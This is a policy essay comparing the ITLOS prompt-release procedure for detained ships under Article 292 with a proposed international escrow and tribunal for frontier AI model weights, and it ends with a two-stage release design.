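Panama's application, *Demande de prompte mainlevée de l'immobilisation du navire* (2001), gives the owner's account. The port had cleared the ship to sail, and armed men stopped it 35 minutes later. They made the captain sign two blank pages at gunpoint. The coastguard believed that 400 tonnes of the fish had come from an unlicensed fishing boat, but Panama produced papers showing that the ship had taken them aboard off Singapore in April.

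On 16 June a Yemeni court ordered the release of the ship, crew and cargo against a "commercial guarantee". A local merchant provided one for the owner's side the same day, promising to pay whatever the court might later award. The coastguard ignored the order and kept the ship, even after the provincial government asked its own security department to carry the order out. The size of the bond was therefore not in dispute.

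Panama applied to the Tribunal on 3 July. On 12 July, six days before the hearing, Yemen's embassy in Germany wrote that the ship was free to sail, and guaranteed that Yemen would load the fish back aboard. ITLOS's *The "Chaisiri Reefer 2" Case (Panama v. Yemen)* (2001) records the settlement and removes the case from the list. (Some of the fish had left the ship in unrefrigerated trucks, so the promise to return it may not have been worth much.)

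The application probably worked because it moved the matter from the coastguard to diplomats, who had more reason to avoid a hearing in Hamburg. This is a guess, but something similar happened in the *Hoshinmaru* case, where Russia set a bond a week after Japan applied.

### What made the rulings fast

The eight judgments took between 21 and 31 days. The ordinary cases over two of the same ships took 556 days for the *Saiga* and more than three years for the *Heroic Idun*. Several features of Article 292 could explain the difference, in rough order of importance: a single question to decide, with a bond that allows the merits to be decided later; consent given in advance; a standing bench; fixed deadlines; a standard remedy; and a low standard of proof.

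The *Saiga* cases are the best evidence for ranking the single question first among the reasons for speed, because the same court dealt twice with the same ship and the same two States. In the first case, the judges asked only whether Guinea had to release the tanker, and they needed just two days of argument. The second case took 18 sittings because they had to judge the arrest, the chase and the shooting and set the damages.

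The first case also had fixed deadlines and the second did not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the question. Interim orders help separate the two, because they also leave the merits open but the judges have no deadline. The Tribunal has generally taken between one and two months over them. A narrow question before an existing court therefore seems to account for most of the difference between years and weeks, even without a deadline.

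The bond makes the narrow question tolerable to the detaining State. Without it, an owner could sail away and ignore the fine, so an order for release might in practice decide the whole case. Judges would then be reluctant to release a ship before closely examining the alleged offence.

Advance consent also made the rulings faster. When Saint Vincent began its full case against Guinea, the two States took 60 days to agree that the Tribunal should hear it, almost three times as long as the whole prompt release case. Under Article 292, the flag State can apply to the Tribunal 10 days after a ship is detained, whether or not the other side agrees.

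Detaining States still object to jurisdiction, but their objections have caused little delay. In the *Grand Prince* case, France pointed out that it had excluded disputes over law enforcement in its zone from compulsory procedures, much as Russia had. ITLOS kept the hearing dates and heard the objection together with the rest of the case. But consent alone does not make a case fast. States also consent in advance to most of the Convention's ordinary arbitrations, and Ukraine's arbitration against Russia over the naval vessels has gone on for more than seven years.

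The Tribunal already had judges in place, which saved the months it can take to appoint arbitrators. According to ITLOS's *The "Camouco" Case (Panama v. France), Prompt Release*, the President set the hearing date on the day Panama's application arrived, and the same happened in the *Saiga*, *Monte Confurco*, *Grand Prince* and *Volga* cases. A court with sitting judges and a registry can also handle late requests. The day before the *Grand Prince* hearing, France said it wanted to add a judge ad hoc. The Registrar gave Belize until three o'clock that afternoon to comment, and the new judge took his oath the next day.

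Around 20 judges sat in these cases, so speed did not depend on a small panel. According to ITLOS, the judges in 1997 left the drafting to a committee of five from the majority. The draft went through two readings and the whole bench then voted, within six days of the hearing. Panama asked for the five-judge Chamber of Summary Procedure in the *Chaisiri Reefer 2* case, but Yemen released the ship before any hearing.

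A change in the Rules shows what the deadlines contributed. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in the "Camouco" Case (Panama vs. France)* (2000) gives 22 days as the normal maximum at the time, and all three judgments under those limits took 21. The Tribunal lengthened the limits on 15 March 2001, six days before Belize applied. Four of the five judgments since then took 30 or 31 days. (The exception was the *Volga*, which the judges finished two days before Christmas.)

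So the judges and the parties tend to use the time they have. ITLOS's *The "Monte Confurco" Case (Seychelles v. France), Prompt Release* shows that, on the day before the hearing, France filed its written response and the judges held their first deliberations. Deadlines clearly matter, but in these cases they moved the date of the ruling by only about ten days. A 30-day limit on the full *Saiga* case would have produced a bad judgment or a missed deadline.

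The standard remedy probably saved less time, a few days at most. Once the judges had written out the terms of the *Camouco* bank guarantee, later applicants could reuse them, which left less to argue about. Belize's request in *Grand Prince* follows that wording closely.

The low standard of proof contributed least to the speed of the rulings, and it seems to have saved no time. The judges did not repeat the looser *Saiga* standard in *Camouco* and *Monte Confurco*, but those cases took the same number of days as *Saiga*.

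### When detaining States complied

There is much less evidence on compliance than on speed. Russia released the *Hoshinmaru* as soon as it had the money, Guinea was slow to release the *Saiga*, and the guarantee for the *Camouco* apparently caused no trouble. For the other three orders, which concerned the *Monte Confurco*, the *Volga* and the *Juno Trader*, there is no release date against which to check compliance.

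One reason for a detaining State to comply is that it gives up little. The owner never had to provide more than roughly US$1.2 million in new security, and the ships were mostly ageing fishing boats of no importance to national policy. Compliance was weaker where the detaining State cared more. In the *Saiga* case, Guinea was protecting its revenue from petroleum duties. Russia treated the *Arctic Sunrise* and the Ukrainian naval vessels as matters of national security or authority, and it released them late and on its own terms. The two Russian cases involved interim orders rather than Article 292 rulings, so they are evidence about how stakes affect compliance more than about Article 292.

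The detaining State also keeps the bond and its domestic case. France could go on prosecuting the master of the *Monte Confurco* while holding a bank guarantee and the value of the fish. The Tribunal's order would have given Russia nothing in return for the Ukrainian sailors, and Russia held out for an exchange of prisoners. But the order for the *San Padre Pio* did not lead to a quick release even though it required a US$14 million guarantee, perhaps because it also covered four men who might face prison.

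The expectation of meeting again is a plausible reason for Russia and Japan to obey the rulings, since they negotiate over salmon every year. Russia had also used the procedure itself, against Australia, and is the only State that has been on both sides of an Article 292 application. This explanation fits the other cases less well. Panama, Belize and Saint Vincent appeared because owners had registered ships there, and they had no obvious fishing relationship with France, Yemen or Guinea that a refusal would have damaged. France did have a different reason to comply. It faced three applications in 14 months, and a State that expects to be back before the same judges within a year may not want to ignore their rulings.

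These cases are too few to establish a compliance rate. The Tribunal made only six release orders, two of them against France. Guinea did not comply at once, but even six prompt releases would have been weak evidence. If States generally disobeyed 40 per cent of such orders, and each decision were independent, all six would still be obeyed about one time in twenty. The sample is also skewed towards cooperative States, because in all six cases the detaining State came to Hamburg and argued. Equatorial Guinea, which took no part in proceedings, sent the ship away.

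The cases also don't show which factors led States to comply, because modest stakes, a bond and a continuing domestic prosecution nearly always occurred together. No State has received an Article 292 order to give up something it regarded as vital.

### Why the applications stopped

Flag States filed nine applications in the ten years to July 2007 and one in the nineteen years since. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 18 more. ITLOS announced no new prompt release case between February and November 2026, although it was busy with other urgent requests. There are four possible explanations for the decline.

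The procedure may have fallen out of use because it succeeded. If detaining States know what the Tribunal would order, they set reasonable bonds themselves and nobody needs to apply. The early cases give this some support. After the *Monte Confurco* judgment, a court on Réunion had to set a bond for the *Grand Prince*. It required 10 million francs to cover possible fines and the ship, which it valued together at 22 million. That was 45 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in the *Monte Confurco* case. The bond had moved a little in the Tribunal's direction, but another court confiscated the ship 11 days later. Yemen and Russia also acted within days of an application. But all this evidence predates the disuse. To show that States' anticipation of the Tribunal's rulings explains the disuse since 2007, somebody would have to compare the bonds that coastal States now set with the ones the judges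 used to order.

Confiscation is the explanation that best fits the timing, because flag States stopped applying right after the *Tomimaru* ruling. An owner whose ship is in a country that confiscates quickly may well conclude that an application is a waste of money. Guinea-Bissau confiscated the Panamanian tanker *Virginia G* in 2009, and Panama brought an ordinary case, which lasted until 2014. But the *Tomimaru* ruling covers only final confiscations, and a flag State that applies soon after the arrest should usually get its judgment before the confiscation is final. The ruling therefore gives flag States a reason to apply quickly rather than stop applying.

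Flag States may also be reluctant to support ships accused of illegal fishing. Belize is the one documented example. Its licence for the *Grand Prince* threatened a penalty of up to US$50,000 for illegal fishing, and its registry, which was already striking the ship off, let the owners apply because it thought this fair. But even a reluctant State has little to do, since the owners' side can run the case once it has a letter of authority. The *Grand Prince* judgment made such half-hearted support riskier, because Belize lost the case as a result of its own papers. The case does not show whether any flag State has refused a letter since 2007.

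The remaining explanation, that applicants now prefer provisional measures, describes a real trend but does little to explain the missing fisheries cases. Trevisanut identified the trend in 2017, and it has continued with the cases of the *San Padre Pio* and the Ukrainian naval vessels. None of those ships had been arrested for fishing or pollution, so provisional measures were the only fast route open to their flag States. For an ordinary trawler, provisional measures are a harder route than prompt release.

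Of the four explanations, confiscation and the shadow of the Tribunal have the most evidence, though neither has much. Part of the decline may also be the end of one unusual run of arrests. Four of the nine early applications came from a single fishery, Patagonian toothfish in the Southern Ocean, in less than three years. The ships were valuable enough to go to court over, the penalties were heavy, and the same two lawyers acted in both the *Camouco* and the *Monte Confurco* cases. Flag States filed only five other applications in the first decade, so the procedure may never have been in as much demand as it seemed.

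## Where the comparison with escrowed weights holds and where it fails

On 12 June 2026 the United States government cut foreign users off from two leading AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a single evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a letter arrived at 5:21 pm, citing national security authorities and ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using the models. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* adds that the order gave no timeline for restoring access and that institutions abroad had no opportunity to appeal.

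A weight escrow is meant to protect a State against this kind of cutoff. If a State had held a claim on an escrowed copy of Fable 5 that June, someone would have had to decide whether the cutoff was wrongful.

### Who decides under the existing proposals

A limited search found no published proposal for holding model weights in escrow between States, and none that applies Article 292 to weights. The comparison with ships is therefore this report's own.

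The closest proposal is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could credibly promise to hold back its AI development. The United States might place resources in escrow, or keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The paper notes, however, that any deposit that is politically feasible today might be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI, and that such a country might be able to steal the deposit back. Escrowed weights also differ from this kind of deposit because they are the thing promised, rather than something a country would lose by breaking its promise.

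Proposals for guaranteed access mostly rely on bargaining power. Chatham House recommends that countries offer frontier AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access. Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for those companies on similar terms, and points out that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more a company loses by cutting it off. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers. He considers a complete cutoff more serious than the other two risks he discusses, price rises and restricted supply, and thinks importers can reduce its effects but not avoid it. They could run their most sensitive applications on their own secure infrastructure, or keep a weaker developer in an allied country as a fallback. Under all of these arrangements, the provider decides whether to cut access, and the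 importer tries to ensure that the provider would lose by doing so.

Governments have discussed something closer to a guarantee. According to 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*, a Ukrainian report, participants at the G7 summit considered a "trusted partners" scheme. Friendly governments and companies would keep access to American models even if the United States imposed new restrictions. In return, they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences and counter competitors such as China. The scheme's scope was still unclear.

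Two other proposals would take some decisions away from the provider. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only States with an internationally certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips, so the certifying body would decide in advance which States qualify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that enforce an agreed set of rules that no single State can rewrite. A State that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing chips without the rules, but only gradually, so other States would have time to react.

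Chips of this kind might make a tribunal unnecessary for rules that a machine can check. But someone would still have to rule on whether a provider State suspended a service because the user had broken the terms or because the State wanted a trade concession, since the chips could not easily detect the difference.

### How quickly a delay uses up a model's value

A detained ship and a suspended model both lose value during a legal dispute. The *Hoshinmaru*'s fishing licence expired six days before the judgment. The research group Epoch AI has measured how long leading AI models stay ahead. It combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and counts the days from a leading model's release to the release of the next model that beats it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

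| | Length |
|---|---|
| The June 2026 cutoff | 18 days |
| Article 292 judgments, from application | 21 to 31 days |
| Median lead of a top model since GPT-4 | about 7 weeks |
| Longest lead since GPT-4 (OpenAI's o1) | 98 days |
| *Saiga* merits case | 556 days |
| *Heroic Idun* merits case | more than 3 years |

An ordinary case is too slow. The judges took many times longer to decide the merits of the *Saiga* case than a typical leading model keeps its lead. Prompt release is faster, but it leaves less time to spare than its reputation suggests. It allows a ruling about six weeks after the detention, including the 10 days for agreeing on a court. If a provider State cut off a model on the day it came out, the ruling would come about a week before the typical model lost its lead.

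However, losing the lead is a strict test, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, and a hospital can go on using the second-best model. When a State has lost access, it matters more how soon it could get an equally good model elsewhere. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On that measure, a six-week procedure takes up about a third of the time in which the escrowed copy is worth having. After a year of litigation, the State would probably win a model worse than one it could download for free.

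The June cutoff is an awkward example for anyone who wants to copy the ship procedure, because it ended before even the fastest ship ruling would have come. An application filed on the tenth day would have been pending for eight days when access returned. It might have pushed the government to act sooner, as Panama's application over the *Chaisiri Reefer 2* seems to have done with Yemen, but nobody would have received any weights.

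A fast ruling is also useless to a State that can't run the model, so a State has to build computing capacity long before it has a dispute. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* recommends local data centres as insurance against a cutoff, but reports that the average wait for a grid connection is two years in America, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea.

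### The release trigger is the whole dispute

The comparison is weakest on the cleverest feature of Article 292, the Tribunal's power to free a ship without deciding whether it fished illegally. The Tribunal can do this because, as one of its judges wrote in the *Camouco* case, the mechanism is "designed to isolate the proceedings" from those in the domestic courts.

Unlike a prompt release case, a dispute over escrowed weights would require the tribunal to decide the merits. If the custodian must hand over the copy when the provider State wrongly cuts off access, the tribunal has to decide whether the cutoff was wrongful. A later court would then have little left to decide except damages.

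Ship cases do raise one question of this sort, namely whether the detaining State was enforcing its fisheries laws. That question alone split the bench in *Saiga*, where five ITLOS judges argued in their dissent that the applicant must establish a "direct connection" between the arrest and such laws. In an escrow case, the judges would have to ask why the provider State acted, and that State would hold most of the evidence.

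The June order shows how little evidence might be available. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. If the developer had to infer the reason for the order, a foreign government would have struggled to prove within a month that the reason was bad. Leicht observes that a supplier who restricts access can always pretend to face constraints outside the contract.

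Provisional measures look like a better precedent in this respect, because judges can order them without finally deciding who is right. A tribunal could restore a State's access to an AI model while the argument about the cutoff continued. But an order to hand over the weights would be permanent in practice, since nobody can reliably undo the handover.

### Why a bond cannot replace the weights

A ship is one object, and money can replace most of what a detaining State gives up by releasing it. Weights are a file that can be copied. According to earlier research quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a person who acquires a model's weights can in some cases make full use of the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control of weights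 once they are published. A State that receives a copy need not publish it, but if a later ruling goes against that State, no court can be certain that the State has deleted every copy.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the release trigger really occurred. Releasing the weights when it did not occur does harm of *R*, from which one can subtract any security *b* that the provider's side recovers. Withholding the weights when the trigger did occur costs the beneficiary State *W*. The expected cost of releasing is therefore (1 − *p*)(*R* − *b*), and the expected cost of withholding is *pW*. As long as *b* is no larger than *R*, releasing is the cheaper course when

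*p* > (*R* − *b*) / ((*R* − *b*) + *W*)

This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning, and the values in the table are illustrations rather than estimates for any real model.

| Situation | *R* | *b* | *W* | Probability needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm, no security | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Moderate harm, good security | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Severe harm, same security | 100 | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
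| Hosted access that the custodian can end | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.29 |

For an ordinary fishing boat, *b* is close to *R*. If the owner is guilty and never comes back, the detaining State still has roughly what it could have won, so the threshold is near zero. The bond therefore lets the judges postpone the merits, because they hardly need to know *p*, the probability that the beneficiary State is right on them. Without adequate security, *p* matters again, so the problems with the trigger and with copying are largely the same.

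For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, most of *R* is harm that no deposit can repair. A threshold of 0.95 is far above the "arguable" standard that the *Saiga* majority used. A tribunal could rarely be that confident after a month's work on disputed facts, so it would nearly always refuse to release the weights. A provider State that understood this could cut off access whenever it had a plausible excuse.

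Under the formula, the provider State can also raise the threshold by promising to compensate the beneficiary for a wrongful refusal, because this lowers *W*. In the first row of the table, compensation worth 4 would reduce *W* from 5 to 1 and raise the threshold from 0.67 to 0.91. That may be a fair exchange for a beneficiary State that mainly wants protection from financial loss, but hardly for one whose hospitals depend on the model.

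Waiting does not help much either. As open-weight models catch up, wrongful release and wrongful refusal both do less harm. If the two harms shrink in the same proportion and no security is posted, the threshold for justifying release stays the same, while the weights lose value.

Reducing *R* directly does help. The custodian could run the model on its own computers and let the beneficiary State use it there, instead of handing over the file. If a later ruling found that the provider State had been within its rights, the custodian could end the access. The beneficiary State would keep whatever it had produced in the meantime, and it might have done some damage, but it would not have the model. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, has the same effect on the threshold as a security worth 8 in the second row.

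Hosted access of this kind depends on keeping the weights in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that confining weights to the data centre that trained them, or to a few others, is one to five years away, with medium feasibility. The security would have to withstand insiders from the country that operates the data centre. This counts against placing the custodian's computers in the beneficiary State, where the government would be the most capable insider. The custodian would also need enough chips to serve a whole country, and the beneficiary State would again depend on someone else's computers.

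### The applicant does not own the weights

A flag State applies on behalf of a shipowner who wants his ship back, whereas a beneficiary State seeking escrowed weights would be asking for the property of a company in another country. Refusing to release a ship harms its owner and crew, but with weights it is the release that would harm the developer.

This changes the incentives before any dispute begins. A shipowner gains nothing by getting arrested, because he can at best recover what he had. A State that moves from hosted access to a copy of the weights ends up better off than before the cutoff, so it might welcome a suspension, or even provoke one by breaking the terms of use in some deniable way. The tribunal would have to ask who really caused the cutoff, which makes the merits harder still. Restoring hosted access avoids most of this problem too, since the State gets back only what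 it was promised.

With escrowed weights, the security would also serve a different purpose. A shipowner's bond secures a possible fine, whereas money that a State pays to receive somebody else's weights resembles a price. If the tribunal sets the amount too low, the State in effect buys a frontier model for less than it is worth.

The developer may agree with neither government. Anthropic disputed the June order, called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, but that doesn't mean it would have wanted a custodian to give its weights to a foreign State. Article 292 makes little provision for a third party with its own interests, because the owner's lawyers usually run the flag State's case. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, the judges refused to hear Greenpeace. A tribunal for weights would need to hear the developer, which would take time.

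### A custodian can carry out the ruling itself

Escrow has one advantage over Article 292, which is that carrying out a ruling requires nothing from the provider State. The Tribunal has to rely on the State that holds the ship, and Guinea, Russia and Equatorial Guinea each delayed or prevented a release. A custodian who already has a copy of the weights can act on the day of the ruling.

The provider State would then focus on controlling the custodian, which it has the legal means to do. According to Lawfare, model weights are the "cleanest fit" for American export control powers because they are the technology itself, which users of a hosted model never receive. An American custodian ordered not to release a file would very probably obey, as Anthropic did in June while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

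A custodian outside the United States would be harder to stop, but sending it the weights would be an export, so the United States would have to permit the deposit. This has some advantage, because the government would decide at the start, when relations are good and it has something to gain, instead of in the middle of a dispute. But permission can be temporary. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after it lifted the June restrictions.

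The custodian's copy of the weights is another target for theft, even if nobody ever brings a case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* treats the theft of weights by a foreign State as one of its main scenarios. A bank guarantee held in Réunion exposed France to no similar risk. Protecting the beneficiary State therefore exposes the developer to a continuing risk, and a developer that thinks the custodian careless will resist the whole arrangement.

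### Would the leading AI States agree?

The United States is not a party to the Convention, so Article 292 does not bind it. But Blazkiewicz traces the prompt release provision to a 1973 American proposal, made after other countries had interfered with American tuna boats in the Pacific. The proposal would have let a ship's owner or operator go to the tribunal directly, which is more than the final article allows.

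The United States wanted the prompt release procedure because it expected to be on the side of the ships. Many States have both a coast and a fleet, so they could be on either side of a case, and Russia has been both applicant and respondent. The roles would be much less balanced with frontier AI. The United States would nearly always be the provider State and could expect to lose something whenever a tribunal ruled against it, so it would need a different reason to consent.

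Export sales are an obvious reason for an exporting country to offer a guarantee. At the G7 summit, French President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access to the technology overnight, this would harm the American companies selling it as well as Europeans. Leicht similarly argues to exporters that a country that finds the import terms unacceptable may try to build its own models, probably badly, and the exporter would lose the sale. Companies might support a guarantee even if their government did not.

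Current American policy points the other way. President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and a State in that position may see little need to reassure its customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes Washington's growing efforts to show that it can reclaim control of frontier AI, including by economic coercion at home. Not all customers accept this. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in controlling such technologies rather than have controls imposed on them, which falls well short of asking for a court.

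China is a party to the Convention and is bound by Article 292, but it refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the 2016 award. Escrow is less pressing for Chinese models for now, because many of the best are open-weight, and a State that has downloaded the weights needs no custodian. Epoch AI lists recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among them. Leicht doubts that importers can count on China continuing to publish their weights.

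Russia's acceptance of prompt release is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that States more readily accept compulsory jurisdiction when the question is narrow. But Russia could lose a prompt release case without any court finding its arrest of the ship unlawful, while a provider State that lost an escrow case would have its cutoff found unlawful. To make the question comparably narrow, the treaty would have to define the trigger for releasing the weights by something a tribunal can check without judging motives, such as the number of days without service.

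### Would a national security exception empty the clause?

A sceptic can argue that the whole idea fails because no government will promise a foreign State access to a powerful model in all circumstances, so any treaty will contain a national security exception. A government that wants to cut off access will invoke it. Since that government can't disclose the intelligence behind its decision, the tribunal will have to take its word, and the treaty will protect the beneficiary State only when the provider State doesn't object to giving access.

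The events of June support this. The government relied on national security from the start of the dispute, gave few reasons and faced no foreign court, so an escrow clause with a broad exception would have made no difference.

The exception's effect depends largely on who decides whether it applies. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a State take certain actions which "it considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that judges can still check whether the required circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations, exist. The United States rejects that reading and says the State alone decides. In the Ukrainian naval vessels case, the Tribunal, like the panel, decided for itself whether the arrest looked like a military activity. Courts can therefore review such claims, but the States that care most about the exception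 are the least likely to accept their rulings.

The judges in the *Saiga* case faced a smaller version of this difficulty when Guinea described its arrest of the ship as customs enforcement. "National security" is a far more flexible label than "customs", and a tribunal would have less information to question it. The Economist expects America and China to restrict access for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. A clause would be most useful against economic and strategic cutoffs, but a government would have a strong incentive to justify them on other grounds.

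The sceptic seems to be right about weights. It is hard to imagine the United States letting a tribunal hand over a frontier model against its stated security interests, and given the size of *R*, it is not obvious that it should. The objection is weaker against smaller remedies. A provider State might agree to forfeit a deposit each time it invoked the exception, without having to justify itself. It would keep control of the weights, and the beneficiary State would have money to spend on a replacement. But the deposit would have to be large enough to influence the provider's decision, and *Demonstrating Restraint* gives good reason to doubt that any government would deposit that much.

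## A fast release procedure for escrowed weights, worked through

If a ruling turns out to be wrong, a custodian can end hosted access, but it cannot take back the weights once it has released them. This suggests a two-stage procedure, with hosted access as the first remedy and release of the weights as the second.

The procedure set out here is a design for States to test, not an existing proposal. They could do so at little expense by depositing a retired model that free models already outperform and arguing a mock dispute over it.

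### Restore access first, decide about the weights later

Suppose again that State A is the provider and State B the beneficiary. When the developer deposits the weights, the two States agree on a standing panel of judges. If State A later cuts off access, State B can apply to the panel at once.

In stage one, which lasts at most 30 days, the panel asks only whether it is plausible that the cutoff was wrongful. If it is, the custodian runs the model for State B as soon as State B has posted security. In stage two, which ends by day 120, the panel decides whether the release trigger occurred:

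- If the panel is highly confident that the cutoff was wrongful, the custodian may hand over the weights.
- If the panel thinks it more likely than not that the cutoff was wrongful, the weights stay in escrow and State B keeps its hosted access until State A restores an equal service.
- Otherwise the custodian ends the access, and State A can claim on the security for any loss.

The treaty would list the grounds on which State A may suspend access, such as a security flaw in the model or a breach of the terms of use. A cutoff would be wrongful if State A had no listed ground, or if it lasted longer or affected more users than the ground required. The panel would therefore mostly not have to judge motives. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* suggests that Washington's real target in the June 2026 cutoff may have been Anthropic, and that foreign users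 were affected only incidentally. Under a test based on motive, a foreign State would have had to prove why a government had quarrelled with a company. With a list of grounds, it could instead have argued that the flaw was too minor to justify the cutoff.

The low standard in stage one resembles the "arguable" test in the *Saiga* case, but stage two applies a stricter test, which addresses Mensah's objection that none would follow. For hosted access that the custodian can end, the earlier illustrative figures gave a threshold of about 0.3, which is a reasonable reading of "plausible".

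The 120 days are a guess. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so after 120 days State B might be able to download a model as good as the escrowed one. A ruling on the weights would then be of little use, but a much shorter period would leave too little time to resolve disputed facts.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the same two kinds of access for a model that several countries train together. Users could reach the model through a central service, or each country could have a licensed operator that receives the weights and runs the model locally. The paper presents these as alternatives, but in this procedure State B would have to win stage two to move from the central service to a local operator. Even then, the weights would go only to the licensed operator, not to government ministries.

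### Rules taken from the ship cases

| Rule | The case behind it |
|---|---|
| Both States accept the panel's jurisdiction when the developer deposits the weights. | *Hoshinmaru*: Russia had consented in advance, so it could not block the case. |
| Only a State on the custodian's register may apply, and the entry on the day of filing settles its standing. | *Grand Prince*: Belize lost because its papers contradicted one another. |
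| State A must give notice of a suspension, and the ground for it, within 24 hours. | *Heroic Idun*: the flag State learned of the planned handover eight days after the detaining State agreed to it. |
| The custodian freezes the weights from the moment of filing. | *Heroic Idun*: the ship sailed the day after the application. |
| A late offer of access narrows the case but does not end it. | *Hoshinmaru*: Russia set a bond a week after Japan applied. |
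| A new law, or a new owner of the developer, does not defeat a pending case. | *Tomimaru*: a Russian court's final ruling on the confiscation left the judges with nothing to decide. |
| The panel rules even if one State stays away. | *Arctic Sunrise*: the Tribunal decided without Russia. |
| The treaty contains the exact text of every order to the custodian. | *Saiga*: Guinea disputed the guarantee and kept the ship for 80 days. |
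| The panel shows how it calculated the security. | *Camouco* and *Monte Confurco*: nobody could tell how the judges reached their figures. |

**Standing.** In ITLOS's *"Grand Prince" (Judgment)* (2001), the judges gave little weight to the Belize registry's letters, partly because they cited no entry in the ship register, and noted that Belize had not treated the ship as its own "at all times material to the dispute". A single register kept by the custodian would avoid both problems. Each entry would name the State, the model and the ministry that may apply. State A could not remove State B's entry after suspending its access. RUSI asks what recourse users have when a developer or government denies them access. The register would give States some recourse, but companies and researchers would still depend on their governments to apply.

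The register covers only models that a developer has deposited. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. State A could restrict each new model in the same way, leaving State B with guaranteed access only to an old one. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require developers to deposit later models too, and State A would probably resist that more than any other rule.

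State B's application freezes the copy as soon as it is filed, so the custodian may not delete, alter, return or move it. The custodian's contract imposes this duty, so it applies before any judge has read the application. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that whoever controls an escrow might be able to destroy what is in it. If State A had acted in bad faith, it would benefit from the weights being deleted. A second custodian should therefore hold a spare copy, although that gives thieves a second target.

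The copy also has to be genuine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that users can gain some confidence about which model they are using by comparing its behaviour and performance with those of a verified deployment. The custodian could regularly compare its copy with the developer's service in this way, and should do so while the service is running, because it may have no reference after a cutoff.

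**New laws.** Hosting the model abroad does not avoid export controls. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in June the department treated access to a model as an export in itself for the first time. A custodian that ran the model for State B might therefore need a licence even if it never handed over the file. State A should grant that licence when the developer makes the deposit, and a law passed during the case could not revoke it. State A's courts might enforce the new law anyway, so the custodian needs its staff and computers in another country.

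A late offer to restore access may not restore the same service. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back with a stricter classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answers them instead. State B might reasonably accept such terms. If it doesn't, the panel should decide whether the service is equal. If the service is equal, the custodian can stop running the model, but the case stays open until day 120 because State A might suspend access again.

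If State A doesn't take part, the panel can more easily find State B's claim plausible. But State A's absence alone should never be enough for a handover, because the panel still has to reach high confidence on the evidence it has. It would have better evidence than the judges had in the *Arctic Sunrise* case, because its experts could test a claimed flaw on the custodian's copy without State A's help.

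In the *Grand Prince* hearing, recorded by ITLOS (2001), Belize asked the judges to fix the wording of the bank guarantee, including a version to use if France returned the fish and gear. For escrowed weights, States can settle the wording before any dispute. The custodian would need one form for opening access, one for ending it and one for handing over the weights, and the panel would fill in only the model, the date and the security. Under the Rules of ITLOS, a State can ask the Tribunal to interpret a judgment whose meaning is in dispute. The panel could also interpret its orders on request, but the custodian would carry out the order while the request was pending.

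### Why weights need the conditions that the Volga judges refused

In the *Volga* case, Australia could not make the ship's release depend on a tracking device or a deposit for good behaviour. The release of weights needs conditions of this kind because nobody can recall a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users who have the weights can also get round the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

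State B may also get more from the weights than State A promised. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic added strong safeguards to Fable 5 and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. Some of the safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so a State with a right to Fable 5 that received the weights alone might end up with something close to Mythos 5.

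The judges in *Volga* were interpreting the Convention, so their ruling doesn't legally prevent the drafters of an escrow treaty from allowing other conditions. But State A should not be free to invent conditions that State B can't meet, so the treaty should list every permitted condition, and the panel should choose only from that list.

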